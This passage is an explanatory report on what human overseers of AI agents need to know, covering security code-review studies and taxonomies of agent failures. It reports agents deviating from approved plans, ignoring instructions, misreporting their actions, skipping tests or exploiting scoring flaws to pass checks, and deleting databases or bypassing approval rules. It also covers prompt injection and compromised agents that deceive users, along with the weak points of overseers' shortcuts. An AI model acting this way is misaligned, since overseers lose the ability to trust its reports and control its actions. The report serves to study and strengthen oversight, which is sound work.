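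Even people who know a subject as well as anyone can leave part of the work unchecked. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center to judge an AI system's answers about papers the scientists had written. The scientists had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and all of them compared the answers with the papers.

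The scientists found errors that few other readers would have noticed. The AI wrote in one answer that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The answer sounded knowledgeable, but a specialist pointed out that diffraction is the only operating principle. Another scientist had asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The AI did not recognize that the system engages only in a crash, never during normal running.

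Only one scientist in ten checked the citations without prompting, although the system often invented authors, titles or page numbers. A few of the others came across a false citation by chance, and one noticed an error in their own name. The scientists knew enough to find these faults, since they could have looked up any reference in minutes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that many did not know how often AI systems invent citations, and that checking references was tedious in a two-hour session. The scientists may also have trusted the references out of habit, because a human colleague who can discuss a paper in detail seldom makes up its reference list.

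A list of questions about particular types of error changed what the scientists found. When they used it, eight of the ten reported false citation details. It added little for errors of scientific content, most of which they had already caught. The system ran on a small, older model, and a current one might invent fewer references, but the list worked by reminding them where to look, which did not depend on the model. However, the list had 34 questions, enough to tire the scientists.

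## Risk knowledge and the faults it reveals

People who know a job well can miss a dangerous step in it because the work looks right, so an overseer needs risk knowledge to notice it. A programmer reviewing a login page usually checks whether customers can log in. The page may pass that check and still let a stranger log in as somebody else.

### What risk knowledge consists of

Risk knowledge includes knowing how a kind of work can go wrong. Someone who checks payments might know that fraudsters pose as suppliers and claim to have a new bank account, and that a payment just under an approval limit deserves a second look. People can write down and teach much of this knowledge.

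Knowing about past failures isn't enough to catch new ones, so the overseer also needs the habit of asking who could exploit a step. In the invoice example, anyone who can send the firm a convincing message about new bank details can choose where €24,000 goes. An overseer with this habit would see the danger without having heard of invoice fraud. The culprit could also be an insider, or even someone who has tampered with the agent.

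Risk knowledge also covers which mistakes are irreversible. The firm can correct a wrong entry in its records whenever someone notices it, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. An overseer who is short of time should check transfers before the agent makes them and leave the records until later.

Finally, the overseer needs to know roughly how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be. If one in 200 messages about a new bank account is fraudulent, skipping the phone call to the supplier on a €24,000 invoice costs €120 on average. If one invoice in ten has a mistyped order number that costs €2 to fix, those mistakes cost 20 cents per invoice on average. The typing mistake is 20 times as common, but the fraud costs 600 times as much on average. An overseer who objected equally to both would waste most of their objections on typing mistakes.

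### Dangerous code that works

Programmers routinely read one another's changes before adding them to a program, a practice called code review. They look for faults that make the program fail and for vulnerabilities, which let an attacker misuse a program that otherwise works. Code review is therefore a good way to test whether people who are skilled at a task also notice its risks.

Researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw.

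Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, put an ordinary bug and a vulnerability into the same piece of code. They asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security at first. Each reviewer's code contained one of two vulnerabilities, both present because the program did not check what the user typed.

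In one version, the program pasted an employee number straight into a database command. Someone who typed a fragment of a command instead of a number could make the database match every employee. This attack, known as SQL injection, appears in textbooks and jokes. In the other version, the program let employees buy extra days of holiday but did not reject negative numbers. An employee who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

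After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative days of holiday | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

About half the reviewers found the ordinary bug, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. Years of professional experience made no significant difference either. Reviewers did better if they said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, or if they reviewed code often. With 146 participants, the study may have missed a weak link between finding the bug and finding the vulnerability, but the result suggests that these are partly separate skills.

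However, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* that more experienced programmers wrote significantly safer code. They asked 159 developers, including freelancers, to write part of a web application, and scored the result for five common kinds of vulnerability. Using Google's AI system Gemini made no significant difference to the code's security, so it did not make up for a lack of experience.

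The two results are compatible. Jost and colleagues told all their participants to pay attention to security, whereas Braz and colleagues' reviewers began without that reminder. Writing safe code may also take less risk knowledge than finding a flaw in someone else's. An experienced programmer may query a database in a standard, safe way out of habit, without thinking about attackers.

### The effect of a reminder

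In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) then tested what happens when reviewers know from the start to look for security problems. They gave 150 people a 160-line change that handled user registration and contained two vulnerabilities. After a certain database error, the program copied the user's email address and readable password into a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

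Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, 1 noticed the password in the log and 7 objected to MD5. Of the 41 who read a definition of a vulnerability and heard that the researchers were interested in security, 19 noticed the password and 25 objected to MD5. The only person to notice the password without a reminder worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about this mistake.

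Two more groups received the same instruction together with a checklist. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers with the instruction, whether or not they had a checklist, were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. This figure compares the odds of success, which rose about eightfold, from 8:25 without the instruction to 84:33 with it. The share of reviewers who found at least one flaw tripled, from 24 per cent (8 of 33) to 72 per cent (84 of 117).

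Earlier experiments on writing code had similar results. The same paper describes two studies by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students built a system for storing passwords. None of the students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords safely. Of those told to make the system secure, 12 achieved some level of security.

Programmers may not realise how rarely they think about security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 people with experience of code review, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they looked for in a review, 9 mentioned security. When later asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it.

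### Missing knowledge or missing attention

If a short instruction can triple the success rate, many reviewers must already have known enough to recognise at least one of the flaws but had not been looking for it. Their explanations fit this. Among reviewers who had no reminder and missed the password in the log, the most common reason given was that they were concentrating on something else, such as whether the code was readable. Only one of the reminded reviewers who missed it gave that reason.

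The reminder did less for people who didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common reason people gave for missing this flaw, with or without the reminder. They gave their reasons after the researchers had revealed the answers, and people may not know why they overlooked something. But it makes sense that an instruction to look for unsafe methods would not help someone who believes the method is safe.

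The checklists had the same limit. One had 22 questions about security, and the other had only the seven relevant to the code. Both covered the two flaws, but neither helped reviewers find more than the instruction alone did. One reviewer said they had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A list of questions did help the NASA scientists find false citations, but they could answer each question by looking up a reference. Some of the code reviewers also ignored their checklist or read it only after finishing.

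Reviewers' failure to spot the negative days of holiday is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge or attention. Any programmer knows what a negative number is, and reviewers were warned that the code contained something dangerous. Even so, 45 of 66 never found the vulnerability, and eight of those 45 mistook the ordinary bug for it. The 45 probably lacked the habit of imagining what a dishonest employee might type. Reviewers who saw the SQL injection needed this habit less, because they could recognise an attack that somebody else had already imagined.

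Braz and colleagues suggest teaching security through memorable attacks instead of general advice about what to check. This should make people aware of more dangers. It might also teach them the habit of thinking like an attacker, although the experiments did not test that.

For an organisation that oversees agents, reminding reviewers to look for harm takes little effort and is worth doing. But the reviewers in the experiments received the reminder only once, just before a single short review, and people may soon stop noticing a message that appears above every plan. The experiments also cannot show how many safe changes a reminded reviewer would delay, because every version of the code contained a vulnerability. That number could be large if the reminder mostly makes people readier to report a problem.

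An overseer also has to notice irreversible steps. The experiments provide little evidence about whether people notice them, because a reviewer can reject code before anyone runs it.

### Years of reviewing

Evidence from real projects helps show which kinds of experience improve risk knowledge. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) studied Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. It compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which a flaw got through.

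Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews overall were more likely to miss the flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may tire and become less careful, that they may have less time for each review, or that finding security flaws may take special skills that reviewers do not learn from ordinary reviewing. Another possibility is that projects send their most difficult changes to their most experienced reviewers.

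The experiment with the holiday program gives some reason to suspect workload or difficulty, because people who frequently reviewed code did better than others on the same code. But the later experiment with the registration program found no significant effect of how often people reviewed, so the question remains open.

Experience with the particular code did help. Reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw if they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, or if they and the programmer had often reviewed each other's work. They also caught more when the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because a known problem made them more careful. They missed more when a change affected many folders. An agent's plan that touches the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank may be similarly hard to check.

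A separate study of the Chromium web browser examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. These reviewers had seen how such code fails, which is more specific experience than having read a lot of code.

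Neither project assigned reviewers at random, so these links do not prove causation. Developers who already cared about security may have volunteered to help fix vulnerabilities. Still, the browser study is encouraging because it suggests that helping to repair past failures could be a practical way to train future overseers.

Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 8 of 66 flaws in access control, the rules about who may do what. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from a single line of code, but to find an access control flaw, they have to understand how several parts of the program work together and then consider who might gain access.

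These figures are not true detection rates. The researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments for words such as "overflow" and "race", and took the missed ones from a list of security bugs discovered later. Nobody can count the flaws that are still hidden. But the difference between 53 out of 53 and 8 out of 66 is too large to dismiss easily.

Code reviewers can sometimes prevent an attack without having one in mind. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examined reviews of OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and PHP, a programming language for websites. In the comments sampled, reviewers mentioned coding weaknesses that could lead to a security problem at least 21 times as often as they mentioned an explicit vulnerability. A reviewer who points out that the program never checks a number may just want tidy code, but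 adding the check can also block an attack.

However, the weaknesses that reviewers raised did not always match the projects' known vulnerabilities. Errors in handling memory and other resources accounted for 17 to 29 per cent of the vulnerabilities, but only 4 to 9 per cent of the weaknesses raised. A team could correct this by comparing its past failures with its recent review comments. An organisation that uses agents could likewise compare its incidents with the reasons its overseers give for stopping plans.

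In about a third of cases, developers acknowledged a concern about a weakness but did not fix it during the review. Charoenwet and colleagues found that for 6 to 9 per cent of concerns, the change went into the program while the discussion was still unresolved. Some of those concerns may have been trivial, but deciding which ones were requires risk knowledge, which includes a sense of how likely and how severe a problem is.

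### Hazards on the road

Driving is another activity that people can do skilfully while being poor at noticing its dangers. A new driver may steer, brake and park well but fail to notice that a child could run out from between two parked cars. Since 2002, learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass a hazard perception test as well as a practical test on the road. They watch video clips filmed from a driver's seat and click when they see a hazard developing. They score more for responding earlier but nothing for a clip in which they click continuously, so no one can pass by treating all ordinary traffic as a hazard.

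Experienced drivers generally notice developing hazards sooner than new drivers, but experience has had mixed effects in code review. Feedback may explain the difference. A driver who misses a hazard often has to brake hard a second later, and remembers it, but a reviewer who misses a vulnerability or an overseer who approves an unsafe plan may find out much later or not at all.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

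A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code might be more wary, but won't know from that what to look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers reviewed code while a device tracked their eyes. They spent longer looking at code labeled as AI-written, but did not review it more thoroughly. The label contained nothing about security, so the study did not test the reminder that worked for Braz and colleagues. Its results still suggest that general wariness of AI is a poor substitute for risk knowledge.

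People with security experience seem to be more selective about what they accept from an AI assistant. Jost and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 students and professionals did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without. Participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and copy it. This was an early assistant, and current models make different mistakes, but a person still needs some basis for deciding which suggestions to reject.

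Warnings and reminders may also work less well when the AI itself confidently recommends the unsafe step. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT to advise 76 people to use MD5. Warnings did not overcome their reliance on the advice. Most of the reminded reviewers objected to the same outdated method in the registration program, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

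Outside the laboratory, developers treat agents' security work with some caution. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related changes among more than 33,000 that coding agents had proposed to popular software projects. The projects accepted a smaller share of these than of the agents' other changes and took longer to review them. But rejection had more to do with how complex and wordy a proposal was than with whether it explicitly mentioned security topics. A reviewer who rejects long proposals and approves short ones could easily approve a dangerous single line. The study measured reviewers' caution, so it does not show how many flaws they missed.

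AI models can also fail to use what they know about security. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave 89 programs back to the AI models that had written them and asked for a security review. A mathematical checking tool had already proved each program vulnerable. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. This resembles the effect of reminding human reviewers about security, but because all 89 programs had flaws, a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored higher.

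Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that look for vulnerabilities in proposed code changes, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026). The paper presents a test for such agents, based on real changes that introduced a vulnerability. An agent gets credit only if it explains the cause, because a human who receives a vague warning still has to do most of the work.

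One flaw the paper discusses was in code that passes messages between two running programs on Windows. To catch it, a reviewer had to know how handles work in Windows (a handle is a program's reference to a file or other resource) and ask whether one program should trust what the other sent. A Windows programmer who never asked that question could miss the flaw, and so could a security specialist who did not know how handles behave.

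## Knowledge of how AI agents fail

An overseer who knows both bookkeeping and invoice fraud could still miss a fault in the invoice agent's work if they believe the agent's reports. Suppose the overseer approves a plan to hold the €24,000 payment until someone phones the supplier. The agent pays anyway and reports that it held the payment. The overseer could discover this by checking the bank account, but they have little reason to check unless they know that agents sometimes depart from an approved plan and misreport what they did.

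### What goes wrong

Two teams published classifications of AI agent failures in late 2026. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents, often ones used for programming. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 accounts of failures and sorted them into 23 categories. They excluded cases where an agent simply could not solve a problem and kept those where it handled the job in a way the user did not expect.

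In 11.5 per cent of the accounts, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 13.0 per cent, it ignored an explicit instruction. In 10.3 per cent, it misreported its own actions. One agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. The language model generates its closing report the same way it generates all its other text, so the report can be wrong even when the software's log of commands is right.

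Agents can also pass a check without doing the job, as they did in 1.9 per cent of the accounts. One company measured its agent on how quickly it resolved customers' complaints, and the agent began marking complaints as resolved before the customers had confirmed a fix. A user told an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it set the tests to be skipped.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents exploited a flaw in how their work was scored. In two of them, the agents mentioned the exploit in their notes or reports before the operator found it in the scores. Reading an agent's notes is therefore worthwhile, but it would not have revealed the exploits in the other two incidents.

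Finally, an agent that handles emails, web pages and documents may follow instructions in them as if they came from its user, a weakness known as prompt injection. In one case, a request that looked like routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records.

People also cut corners, exaggerate what they have done and fall for tricks. But overseers learned to judge work by dealing with people, and a person who writes a careful plan and a precise report has usually done careful work. A similar plan and report from an agent are much weaker evidence that the work was careful.

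The percentages do not measure how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys them and can only post about what they notice. In a follow-up survey by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 were familiar with it, but only 4 of 17 said an agent had ever gamed a check on them. Some of the other 13 may not have noticed. People expected the failures they considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. These were opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show what people would catch in practice.

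Overseers' knowledge of agents may also go out of date quickly. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of accounts in which agents departed from plans or instructions fell from 31 to 21 per cent. Complaints that agents wasted resources, ran on without making progress or stopped too early became more common. An overseer who learned about agents in early 2025 might now be looking for the wrong faults.

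### Failures when nobody is watching

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. It compares incidents in which a person took part at each step with those in which the agent worked more independently. All 12 types occurred in both groups, but greater independence changed the form they took.

A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until somebody uses it, but an agent can build on its own mistake. The coding agent Lovable once wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The flaw reached more than 170 applications before anyone noticed, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

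In other incidents, people noticed the problem but had no time to stop it. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents of this type, 54 of which involved the more independent agents. They warn against treating such counts as rates, since public databases include only reported incidents.

An approval step does not always prevent harm. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An approval step can also be missing for the one action that matters, or reviewers may approve actions without really checking them.

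Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database although its user had told it to make no changes. An overseer therefore needs to know which limits the software enforces and which are only instructions. The small firm's agent may split payments even if it is told never to. The bank's rule about second signatures applies whether or not the agent cooperates, though the agent may look for a way around it.

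### How developers check agents' work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews may partly reflect one company's habits.

The developers knew a good deal about how agents fail. One had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Another noticed that after half an hour or an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. A third found that correcting an agent partway through a task rarely worked, and preferred to stop it and start again with better instructions.

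Many of them therefore put their effort into the start of the job, when they restricted what the agent could do, drafted a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and mostly checked the result afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that these overseers used to check results.

The most important shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. If the plan looked good, developers assumed the code was good too. One said he looked at the plan and the result but did not care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of time, because a plan is much shorter than the code and the developer has often helped to write it. But a plan written before the work starts cannot show whether the agent followed it. The shortcut works as long as the agent keeps to the plan, so a developer could use it successfully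 for months and still not notice when the agent departs from the plan.

Another shortcut was to accept code if it passed its tests. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code, provided that humans took full responsibility for the tests. That condition is hard to meet because agents sometimes skip or alter tests, and even unaltered tests can leave out the case that would reveal a defect, as happened with the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

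Developers also skimmed the agent's output, explanations and summary to see if anything looked wrong. One checked whether the agent's actions matched its stated reasons. This can expose a contradiction, but the stated reasons can match the actions and still be false. Another estimated that 10 per cent of the time an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and said it sounded as confident then as when it was right.

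Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One had released a feature written in the programming language Go, which he had not known a month earlier. He said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the result is correct, but two models that learned from similar material may make the same mistake.

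Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything that agents produce. This is reasonable, and the developers used them selectively. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. But the shortcuts rely on the plan, the tests and the agent's explanations, and Reddit users describe all three as sources of failure. An overseer with agent knowledge would also check something besides the agent's account, such as the changes to a file.

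The interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer not to watch. For longer tasks, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess what an agent is doing while it runs, because reviewing only its output does not catch errors reliably.

Giving overseers more to read may not be enough to help them catch an agent's errors. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

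### When the agent deceives its user

The developers mostly described agents that fail by accident. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker compromises an agent so that it deceives its user. They built a platform called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people, most of whom used AI frequently or every day. Each person worked with an agent on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or comparing ways to travel. The agent was compromised in every task.

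Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants in the basic condition, who saw only a general notice at the start, noticed something 8.6 per cent of the time and correctly identified the problem 2.7 per cent of the time. Awareness of the stakes did not help much. Participants rated the medical task the most serious but noticed something in only 7.3 per cent of cases.

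Other participants received stronger warnings. The table shows how often people noticed something, with separate figures for those who had advanced IT or coding skills.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder with every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

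Warnings seemed to help most when the result was easy to check. With the interrupting alert, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for a cover letter, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for the travel comparison, which takes more work to verify. Everyone worked with a compromised agent, so the experiment cannot show whether warned people were better at recognising deception or just more willing to say something seemed odd. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes for the three conditions, so comparisons between them call for some caution.

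### Whether technical professionals notice less

Li and colleagues call the lower figures for technical professionals the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the content of an agent's work while trusting the process that produced it. If so, technical knowledge could make someone a worse overseer.

The evidence for this is weak. Li and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of participants, but the figures match shares of tasks. In the basic condition, the professionals' 6.8 per cent corresponds to 14 of 207 tasks, and the other participants' 9.6 per cent to 33 of 342. Across all conditions, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed something at least once.

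The paper reports no statistical test of the gap between the two groups. If both were equally good at noticing, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in four. Across all three conditions, professionals noticed the problem in 44 of 357 tasks and the others in 84 of 552, a difference that could also easily be chance. Both calculations treat each task as independent, but each person did three, so the evidence is probably even weaker. The gap points the same way in all three conditions, but that is not enough to establish a paradox.

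Another problem is that "professional" meant someone with IT skills, even in tasks unrelated to IT. A programmer preparing a medical report counted as a domain professional, but a nurse without IT skills did not. Most of the tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether people miss deception in their own field.

The label fits better in the two programming tasks, where professionals noticed the deception 0 and 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.1 and 13.5 per cent for general users. But only about 60 people did each task in the basic condition, so these differences amount to a few people. Li and colleagues also recommended the programming tasks to people with technical jobs or more than three years of coding experience, so some of the general users may have been capable programmers.

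Li and colleagues found stronger evidence on education. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 10.7 per cent for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. The researchers take this as support for the paradox, but a doctorate in an unrelated field such as history does not give someone expertise in hiring or travel booking.

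Their explanation could still be right. It resembles what the developers said about reading the plan and the result and ignoring everything in between. But the paper offers little direct evidence for it. Li and colleagues also say that all users, expert or not, became too absorbed in the task to think about security, which would not explain why professionals did worse. The remark they quote in support comes from a single IT professional. A better test would be to give doctors and programmers one medical task and one programming task each, and compare how each group did inside and outside its own field.

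The paper attributes success to a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed the deception 24 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the rest. But noticing the deception would itself make the output seem inconsistent, so this doesn't show that a questioning attitude came first. People who said beforehand that they checked an AI's work more often were no more likely to notice the deception.

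### Whether using agents teaches this knowledge

Staff may not learn how agents fail just by using them. In HAT-Lab, frequent users noticed something 8.0 per cent of the time and less frequent users 10.3 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Only 39 of the 303 participants were in the less frequent group, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. But experience with agents did not help programmers find the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* either.

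Everyday use may teach people mainly that agents usually work. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work carefully at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Bad experiences with AI seem to help people notice deception. HAT-Lab participants who reported an earlier problem with AI, or were unsure whether they had had one, noticed something 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent for those who reported none, a statistically significant difference. Even so, the first group missed more than nine deceptions in ten. The difference could also arise because observant people catch more failures in everyday use and so have more bad experiences to report.

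In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They also rated it as less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned how to deal with it, or they may have just become used to it. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant learned to read the list of actual changes before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

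People may not remember such lessons when they need them. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When the participants later read short scenarios, at least one of them recognised each category. An organisation could likewise use written cases to remind overseers of failures they have already seen.

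New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent of sessions, but also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

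This could mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. But someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. The figures don't show whether the interruptions were justified, so experienced users may be better at recognising trouble or just quicker to stop the agent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that part of the move away from approvals may come from users changing a default setting they disliked.

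Approving every action may not teach people much about how agents fail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But somebody who approves almost every request and almost never sees anything go wrong gets little practice in recognising harmful ones.

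*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a human working with a team of agents on three X-ray experiments. The human caught 12 per cent of some agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. The increase might reflect learning, but three experiments are too few to tell. The human also made mistakes, and once said that the team had not collected any data yet. The lead agent corrected this by checking the files.

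Formal training could teach what everyday use does not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The details here come from the medical newsletter AI-Rx. Forty-four physicians had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to maintain independent judgement. They then diagnosed six cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

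The trained physicians still leaned towards the wrong suggestions, and the newsletter concludes from this that training does not prevent over-reliance on AI. But every physician in the trial had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced over-reliance, only that it did not eliminate it. The physicians also judged only single diagnoses, so the trial did not test whether training helps people notice that an agent has departed from a plan or misreported its actions.

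It is harder to train people not to over-rely on an AI because its good advice can be very valuable. In another Pakistani trial, described by the university LUMS, physicians who used GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 per cent for those without it. A physician who learned to distrust every suggestion would lose much of that benefit.

Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks, much as pilots practise emergencies in a flight simulator. Among HAT-Lab participants who had received one of the stronger warnings and noticed a deception, more than 90 per cent said they would be more careful in future. The experiment did not test whether they became more careful, and the figure excludes the participants who noticed nothing, who most needed the lesson.

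## One person with both kinds of expertise, or several people

An overseer may need domain knowledge, risk knowledge and agent knowledge to judge a single plan. An organisation can look for one person who has enough of each, or divide the job among several people.

### A plan to tidy a customer database

Suppose a firm that sells and installs electric heaters asks an agent to clean up its customer database, which is full of duplicates and old accounts. Three specialists could read the agent's plan. The domain specialist has managed the firm's customer records for years, the risk specialist investigates data losses and leaks, and the agent specialist knows how AI agents fail. The table lists the plan's six steps and the knowledge a reader needs to see what is wrong with each.

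| Step | What is wrong with it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the database to the disk it is already on | One failure or one wrong command could destroy both copies | Risk |
| Merge records that share an email address | Couples and small businesses often share an address, so separate customers would become one record | Domain |
| Delete accounts idle for three years | They hold the only record of who bought the older heaters | Domain and risk |
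| Silence alerts during the job | Nobody would hear about it if the agent departed from the plan | Risk and agent |
| Send the table to an outside service that corrects addresses | The notes column contains door codes that customers gave to installers | Domain and risk |
| Run the agent's own tests and report the result | The agent may write tests that its work is bound to pass | Agent |

The domain specialist knows that people buy a heater once and rarely log in again, but thinks of their idle accounts as clutter. The risk specialist knows that a firm must be able to reach its customers if a heater turns out to catch fire, but assumes the sales records are stored somewhere else. Either could approve the deletion, because somebody has to put the two facts together to see the danger.

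The risk specialist might likewise accept the transfer to the outside service because the service has signed a contract and needs only names and addresses. The domain specialist knows about the door codes but may not ask who else could get hold of the table. A risk specialist might also let a well-tested script run without the alerts, because a script does the same thing every time. An agent specialist knows that an agent may act differently from one run to the next, but may not know what the alerts would have caught.

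Each step also makes the others more dangerous. Deleting the wrong accounts would only be a nuisance if the firm had a good backup elsewhere and somebody got an alert the same day. With the alerts off and the only backup within the agent's reach, one wrong command could destroy everything without anyone noticing.

One specialist is not enough to review this plan, even though any of the three would send it back. If only the domain specialist reads it, they will object to merging records by email address. The agent then offers to match names and street addresses as well, and the revised plan looks fine to the specialist, but it still deletes the record of who owns the older heaters.

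### Ways of combining two fields

A dual expert has both domain knowledge and risk knowledge, each good enough to judge a plan. In Collins and Evans's terms, there are three ways to become one.

A person can have contributory expertise in the domain and interactional expertise in risk, like a database manager who has sat through years of meetings with security staff about what went wrong. Someone who investigates data losses for a living may have the reverse, after working alongside the customer records team long enough to speak its language. A person can also have contributory expertise in both, like a database manager who later spent several years investigating data losses.

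No experiment seems to have compared these mixes, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence. Talking to specialists should be enough to learn about dangers they have already identified, such as the weakness of MD5. Learning to imagine new attacks, such as entering a negative number of holiday days, may take practice at attacking systems or repairing them after an attack. The results from the Chromium browser also support this.

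Practice in the domain matters most in young fields, so a fruit-fly laboratory probably needs a biologist who has learned about risk from others. In a mature field like bookkeeping, a fraud investigator who has learned the field's terms might do well. Someone who has practised both the domain and risk work is better than either, but has to train in two fields.

Agent knowledge doesn't fit this scheme so neatly, because it goes out of date quickly and long experience is worth less than recent experience.

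### The case for one person

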